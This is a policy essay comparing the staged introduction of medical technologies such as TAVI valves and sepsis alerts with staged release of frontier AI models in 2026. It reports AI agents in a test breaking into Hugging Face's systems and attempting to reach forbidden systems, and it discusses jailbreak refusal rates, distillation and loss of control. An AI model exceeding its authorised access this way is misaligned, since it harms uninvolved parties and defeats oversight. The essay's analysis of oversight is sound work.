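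In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, of which the model flagged 843 and missed 1,709. It also flagged so many patients without sepsis that staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the septic patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert was most likely to help those patients.

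Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as its customers were supposed to do. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) had more favourable results in a small trial in Cleveland, which randomised about 600 emergency patients and sent the alert to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours in the other group. A mediocre alert may still help if someone is assigned to act on it.

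In 2022 Epic released a revised model that hospitals could train on their own records. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model's predictions were no better than chance when they counted only those made before doctors began to suspect sepsis. The same year, the FDA authorised its first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis, made by Prenosis. Unlike in MASAI, where the order was the reverse, hospitals used Epic's model widely before it was independently tested, and Epic redesigned it after that.

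### What a TAVI-style scheme would require of a sepsis alert

Suppose that regulators and Medicare had introduced such an alert in stages. The thresholds in this scheme are illustrative.

| Stage | Sites | Use of the alert | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five named hospitals | The software runs silently and staff do not see the alerts | It flags at least 60% of cases before treatment starts, with no more than five alerts per true case |
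| 2 | Twenty hospitals | Staff see alerts on randomly chosen wards | Fewer patients with sepsis die on those wards |
| 3 | Any hospital that reports its data | Staff see alerts on all wards | Yearly review, with a return to stage 1 after a major update |

Each hospital would name an accountable team, similar to the heart team in TAVI. It might consist of an intensive care doctor, a senior ward nurse and the person who runs the software, and any of them could switch the alert off. The doctor and nurse would see harm from false alarms that the software manager might miss.

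The hospital would record every admission, including those without an alert, because those include the cases the software missed. For each admission it would keep the software version, the scores, the staff's response, the time of the first antibiotic and the outcome. Reviewers who did not know the scores would decide which patients had had sepsis.

A hospital admitting 20,000 people a year would complete the first stage in under four months. Investigators would need about 380 patients with sepsis to measure, to within five percentage points, the share of cases flagged. At Michigan's sepsis rate, that means roughly 5,800 admissions. Patients would face almost no risk, since nobody would act on the alerts. TAVI had no such stage, because doctors could not test the valve in a patient without implanting it.

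Showing that the alert saves lives would take far more patients. If 15% of people with sepsis die and the alert prevents one in ten of those deaths, a trial would need about 17,000 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Finding them would take more than 250,000 admissions, or about eight months at 20 hospitals of that size. Randomising wards instead of patients would require even more. Such a trial would still be much faster than the TAVI trials, and hospitals already record most of the data.

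Medicare could not restrict a sepsis alert by withholding payment, as it did with TAVI, because it pays no separate fee for the alert. It could offer a temporary payment to hospitals that take part, but others could still buy the software from their own budgets. It could also make reporting a condition of treating any Medicare patients, but exclusion from Medicare would be a drastic penalty for mishandling one alert. A staged introduction would therefore have to rely more on a regulator's control over sales than TAVI's did.

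### Updates, drift and missed diagnoses

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 was available to clinics from December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main result came out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, it would also have sent about 5% more mammograms to a second radiologist.

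Before the update, 90 of the 200 interval cancers had the top score, and afterwards 89 did. But 23 had moved up to the top score and 24 had moved down from it, so the update would have changed which women got a second reading. Radiologists made all the original diagnoses without AI, so the comparison cannot show whether the update would help them find more cancers.

TAVI valves also changed between trials, but Edwards could not alter a valve already inside a patient, whereas a software company can change its product in every hospital at once. A new five-year trial for each version is not feasible, but regulators can instead approve a method of testing updates. One Airlock product, an NHS tool that summarises patients' records at discharge, has a change plan of this kind. Its developers continuously monitor measures such as the rate of invented content and block any update that fails on them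 (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026).

The Airlock also found that a tool can go beyond its approved use without anyone deciding that it should, whereas TAVI is used off-label only when a doctor chooses to. TORTUS, a program that drafts notes from consultations, produced material outside its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails, and in 20% with them. This makes the patient gate much harder to enforce on such software.

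TAVI operators probably improved as they did more procedures, but people who supervise AI may get worse with practice. The MHRA warns that users may check a reliable tool less carefully as they come to trust it. A minimum number of cases would then be a poor test of whether someone can supervise AI safely. DeepX, a company in the Airlock, considered gradually removing the doctor's confirmation from its skin cancer tool, which could change the risk to patients even if the model stayed the same.

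A missed diagnosis is also harder to detect than a failed valve. A leaking valve shows up on an ultrasound scan, and the device is known. When a woman is diagnosed with cancer a year after a clear mammogram (an interval cancer), the tumour may have been visible, invisible or not yet there at the time of screening, and a radiologist also read the image. At MASAI's standard rate, a programme that screens 10,000 women would have about 18 interval cancers on average. If a faulty update raised that by a fifth, to about 21, the increase could easily be mistaken for chance. Only a large pooled registry or a randomised comparison could reveal the problem.

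### Proposals for conditional access

The UK has gone furthest towards proposing a staged scheme. The MHRA's *Statement of Policy Intent* (2025) sets out plans for time-limited access to innovative devices that meet an unmet clinical need, starting with diagnostics. Manufacturers would have to collect data and keep progressing towards full approval. The scheme is close to the way TAVI began, with inoperable patients.

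On 10 September 2026, an independent commission set up by MHRA went further and recommended staged authorisation for new AI models, which it compared to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision until there was evidence that it was safe enough for fuller authorisation (MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)). Early users could be hospitals able to demonstrate "AI readiness", according to the health technology news site HTN (*National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The commission also wants contracts to divide responsibility between manufacturer and hospital, and patients to have access to redress when care falls short. The government has not yet responded.

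In March, commissioners had discussed accrediting such hospitals and disagreed about how workable it was. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) record that they wanted a definition of readiness first, and stronger monitoring after sale. They also insisted that early access should not reduce the manufacturer's duty to show that its product is safe and improves outcomes. Jennifer Dixon, a commissioner and head of the British charity the Health Foundation, thought the main question would be whether the NHS had the staff and systems to monitor AI at scale.

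Another drawback of accreditation, as with TAVI, is that the best-equipped hospitals would produce the early evidence, and their results might not hold elsewhere. Patients near other hospitals would wait longer for the AI, including in areas where a shortage of radiologists makes it most useful. The commission could reduce both problems by reserving some early places for ordinary hospitals and paying for the staff they need to take part.

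Many products would fall outside the scheme. Manufacturers of software in the lowest risk class can register it on their own declaration, and the commission thinks some of these products need more scrutiny before use. The MHRA does not regulate a program as a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises consultations for a clinician to review. The Airlock's results with TORTUS suggest that this distinction may not hold in practice, because a program sold for note-taking can start to produce clinical advice.

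## Could general-purpose AI models be released the way TAVI was?

A general-purpose AI model, such as one of the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single purpose, so it cannot go beyond that purpose in the way a note-taking program does when it starts giving clinical advice. The same model can draft a letter, explain a laboratory method or find a flaw in a web browser. Its developer cannot test every use in advance, but can decide who gets the model first and which requests to block.

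### Staged release from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, tried a staged release in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but one company could not hold the technology back for long. Two graduate students published a copy similar in size to the full model before OpenAI released it.

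Developers of the most capable models now usually keep the weights, the numbers that determine how a model operates, on computers they control. Users reach the model over the internet, so the developer can open or close access at any time. The strictest limits on access in 2026 concern hacking. In April, Dataconomy (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted a model called Mythos to around 50 organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes a much broader programme, open to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, in which higher levels of verification unlocked more powerful features.

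In June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went to the public, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that this version automatically passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Anthropic lifted some safeguards in the other version, Mythos 5, and gave it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government.

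The company kept this split for the next two versions and gradually admitted more users to Mythos. In September, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported a wider programme in October. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 when it came out in November.

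OpenAI staged the release of its own flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gave the model its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical". With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers, with a larger group of defenders to follow. It did not name the testers, explain how it chose them or say what results would justify admitting more.

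Ordinary users waited a much shorter time. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying customers would get it "in the coming days". A stage lasting days can reveal common faults but is too short to reveal rare ones.

OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. So a developer will sometimes hold back a model that fails its own standard, even in a fierce commercial race. But OpenAI set the standard, judged the result and decided when the successor had passed. In the first American study of TAVI, the FDA, not Edwards, decided when more patients could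 be treated.

### Why trusted users go first

TAVI was offered first to the patients who had least to lose, whereas AI developers start with the users they trust most. This order has an advantage that TAVI lacked, because defenders can make the next stage safer by repairing flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used that model, which is specialised for security work, to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's makers had begun releasing fixes by the time the first vetted customers received the model in November.

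This works only if the repairs keep up. OpenAI also said the model had helped develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The company planned to extend access to all approved customers in the same security programme within weeks. A TAVI-style gate would make that expansion depend on a result, such as the share of serious flaws already fixed.

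The early users, like TAVI's first patients, are also poor evidence about later ones. Suppose 3,000 vetted people use a model for a month and none misuses it. The rate of misuse among such people could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 out of 100 million ordinary users would misuse it every month. The rate among the public could be even higher, because the developer chose the first users for their good intentions.

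### TAVI's gates applied to AI models

Each of TAVI's gates has a rough counterpart.

| TAVI gate | AI counterpart | Nearest measure | Who can enforce it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Users and uses | Filters that block or redirect risky requests | The developer | Outside approval of the permitted uses |
| Centres | Vetted organisations | Trusted-access programmes | The developer | A common standard for admission |
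| Heart team | Independent evaluators | METR's access to Anthropic; audits under Illinois's SB 315 | The developer; Illinois | Power to stop a release |
| Registry | Incident and usage reports | Incident reporting under EU and Californian law | The European Commission; California | Counts of use in a common form |
| Payer | Anyone who can withhold access or money | EU power to restrict or withdraw a model | The European Commission | A decision before release |

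**Users and uses.** A doctor can implant a valve off-label without asking the manufacturer, whereas an AI developer can check every request. In principle this makes the first gate stronger than TAVI's, but the filters block some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's restrictions), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

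If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The true figure may be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further filters and can suspend accounts. Still, a refusal rate that sounds high offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. Stricter filters also block legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and Anthropic said Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than its predecessor, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. The companies alone decide how to balance preventing misuse against allowing legitimate work.

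**Vetted organisations.** Medicare published the number of procedures a hospital needed before it could start TAVI. Each AI developer sets its own rules for who gets access, and an organisation that one rejects can apply to another. The developer of Mythos 5.1 gave access only to American organisations, which left out hospitals and water companies elsewhere that use much of the same software and face the same attackers.

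The US government has a small part in this gate. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). They can also work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Both steps are voluntary. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement, so a developer can release its model whatever the officials find.

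**Independent evaluators.** In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still cannot see customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need the company's approval to publish.

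OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies promised in September to work with outside auditors or evaluators under a voluntary White House accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits through legislation, which is a firmer basis than a promise.

A heart team decides whether a patient has TAVI, but METR can only publish a warning. AI companies also choose their own evaluators, much as valve manufacturers chose which trials to fund. According to The Decoder, one of these companies, Anthropic, has proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that a developer could not pick the most lenient.

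**Incident and usage reports.** California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. These reports resemble a list of deaths after TAVI without the number of patients treated. Ten incidents in a month might mean that a model is dangerous or only that many people use it. The TVT Registry avoided this problem because hospitals had to enter every patient.

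Developers could supply the missing figures, since they know how often people use each version and how often the filters intervene. They seldom know what users do with the answers. A hospital can check whether a TAVI patient is alive after a year, but a developer whose model answers a question about software flaws may never learn whether the user repaired a system or attacked one.

Commercial pressure has already weakened one source of data. In June, Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to detect new kinds of attack. It admitted that this could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Customers objected, and OpenAI offered eligible customers a service with no retention. By November, Metz was reporting in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that business customers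 would be able to store the data themselves. Anthropic's software will still scan the data and send alerts, but the company will not be able to read the conversations that triggered the alerts. This protects confidential information but makes a shared registry of incidents harder to build.

No buyer of AI has the power that Medicare had over TAVI. Governments could require staged release in their own contracts, and cloud companies could refuse to run models that skipped it, but a developer could look for other customers or other computers to run its model on.

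The European Commission has the strongest existing power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, carry out its own evaluations, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. This is closer to Europe's treatment of ACURATE neo2, where regulators acted after the valve was on sale, than to the FDA's premarket approval.

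Without an outside payer, the companies that control access also profit from widening it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slower pace, was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That interest is a good reason to give the final decision to someone else, though it does not make Anthropic's safety proposals wrong.

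### Harm to people who never agreed

A TAVI patient accepted the risk of the procedure and stood to gain from it. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients who suffer may never have used the model. The ethical case for starting with people who have no alternative depended on the same person bearing the risk and receiving the benefit, so it does not apply to general-purpose AI models.

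One reply is that societies already permit activities that endanger bystanders, such as driving and flying, under public rules and with compensation for people who are hurt. This is reasonable, but it supports gates run by a public authority more than gates run by a company.

Another reply is that holding a model back can also harm bystanders, because attackers may obtain a similar one while defenders go without. This is a strong argument for giving defenders early access, but a much weaker one for giving everyone the same functions soon afterwards.

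### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Open weights have benefits, including independent research and lower costs, but users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the copies back. When Boston Scientific withdrew the ACURATE valves, it could not remove them from patients who already had them, but no new patients received them. People can keep copying open weights even after the developer withdraws the model.

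Other developers can also gradually copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on large numbers of its answers. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that rivals have used this method to approach the abilities of leading models without matching their safeguards. It estimates that new defences have cut the data these rivals collect by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger, and no outside body has confirmed the estimate, but a developer's restrictions on its own model still do not bind those who copy it.

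A gate can still give defenders time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months and says that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Defenders can fix many security flaws in a few months if they have access to the model during that time. Developers could also publish the weights last, after a closed version has been widely used without serious incidents. OpenAI released GPT-2 in a similar order, although it published the weights of the smaller versions along the way.

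### Trials of a technology that affects everyone

TAVI trials had control groups, but there is no control group for an AI model's effects on society, because those effects also reach people who don't use the model. For example, an attacker with access in one country can strike a target in another, and a wave of convincing false news spreads to people without access too.

Developers could use randomised trials to answer some narrower questions. If more organisations apply for early access than a programme can admit, a lottery could decide who goes first. If 20% of the organisations on the waiting list would suffer a serious breach within six months, and early access cut this to 10%, a trial would need about 400 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's programme already includes hundreds of teams, so a trial of this size is feasible. If breaches were ten times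 rarer, the trial would need about 4,600 organisations. No realistic trial would be large enough to detect an effect on the rarest and worst harms.

Releasing a model in different regions at different times would produce some evidence of its wider effects, but this evidence would be as hard to interpret as the comparisons of TAVI use between European countries.

The speed of development is a further problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and, according to its *Announcements*, Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each had a successor within 12 weeks. At that pace, a trial with a one-year outcome would still be running when the model's fourth successor appeared. OpenAI has updated its smaller models even faster. Its *Release* list shows GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

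TAVI had a milder version of this problem, since Edwards had replaced the valve tested in PARTNER 2A by the time its results came out. AI regulators could approve a method for testing updates, as the FDA does for some clinical AI, and require new evidence when an update adds a dangerous ability. A stage of a few weeks can also reveal some harms, since thousands of people trying to defeat a new filter may find its weaknesses within days. It is too short to show how a model affects employment or people's ability to think for themselves, because those effects may take years to emerge, as valve failure does.

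### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because this happened during testing, controls applied at release would have come too late to prevent it.

OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its commercial service would probably have prevented the breach. If so, the models were more dangerous in the laboratory than in commercial use. The company also simulated the test with the safeguards off, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the simulation around an incident it already understood, and the next failure may be different.

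TAVI killed some patients in its early trials, but they had agreed to take part, whereas Hugging Face had not. The first gate for AI therefore has to come before testing, or even before training. Developers have taken some steps of this kind. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the breach while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems after a later pause, with their internet access cut off.

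Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as intended). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay did not affect the models already on sale. The company also plans to try waiting 14 days after finishing an advanced model before using it in research to improve future ones.

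These steps show that earlier gates are practical, at least for short periods. But a developer can shorten a voluntary pause when a competitor catches up, and people outside the company may not know what it is testing. A public gate at this stage would need inspectors with access to the laboratory, so evaluators like METR matter more than any check on the finished product.

### Proposals for phased release

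Several writers have used medical regulation as a model for AI. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would approve certain algorithms before sale. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA's oversight of medical products to argue that developers should have to prove their models safe and that regulators should keep checking them after release.

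Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They pointed out that it is hard to define the product that a regulator would approve, that some harms are too uncertain to put a probability on, and that harm can spread from one user to others. They did not reject approval altogether, and expected better testing methods to solve some of these problems. None of the three proposals is modelled on TAVI. Following TAVI's example would add its post-approval controls to them.

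The most detailed recent proposal comes from Amodei, Anthropic's CEO. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Under the plan, regulators could block internal training as well as commercial release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, several times longer than the wait Anthropic is trying.

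That plan would remove the largest difference from TAVI, because someone outside the company could refuse permission. Its critics think it would still allow too much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill to do so with Senator Bernie Sanders. Their objection challenges an assumption behind any staged introduction, that the later stages are worth reaching. With TAVI, a failed stage would have harmed a limited number of patients, and doctors could have returned to surgery. If a model could escape human control, it might be impossible to go back, and an approval process that worked nine times out of ten would not be good enough.

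### Could it be negligent not to stage a release?

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI model might argue that its developer was negligent to release it to everyone at once. Courts ask whether a defendant took reasonable care, and they treat industry custom as evidence of this but not as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic already stage access to their most dangerous functions, so a developer that did not would find it hard to call staging impractical. A developer that followed industry custom could still lose if a court thought the usual stages too short. The injured person would also have to prove that staging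 would have prevented the harm, which would be difficult if the harm came from an attacker who could have used another company's model. This is inferred from general negligence law, and courts may treat AI differently. New safety legislation might not protect developers either. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that, under a proposal by Anthropic's head, Amodei, developers could still be sued for negligence even if they had followed the new rules.
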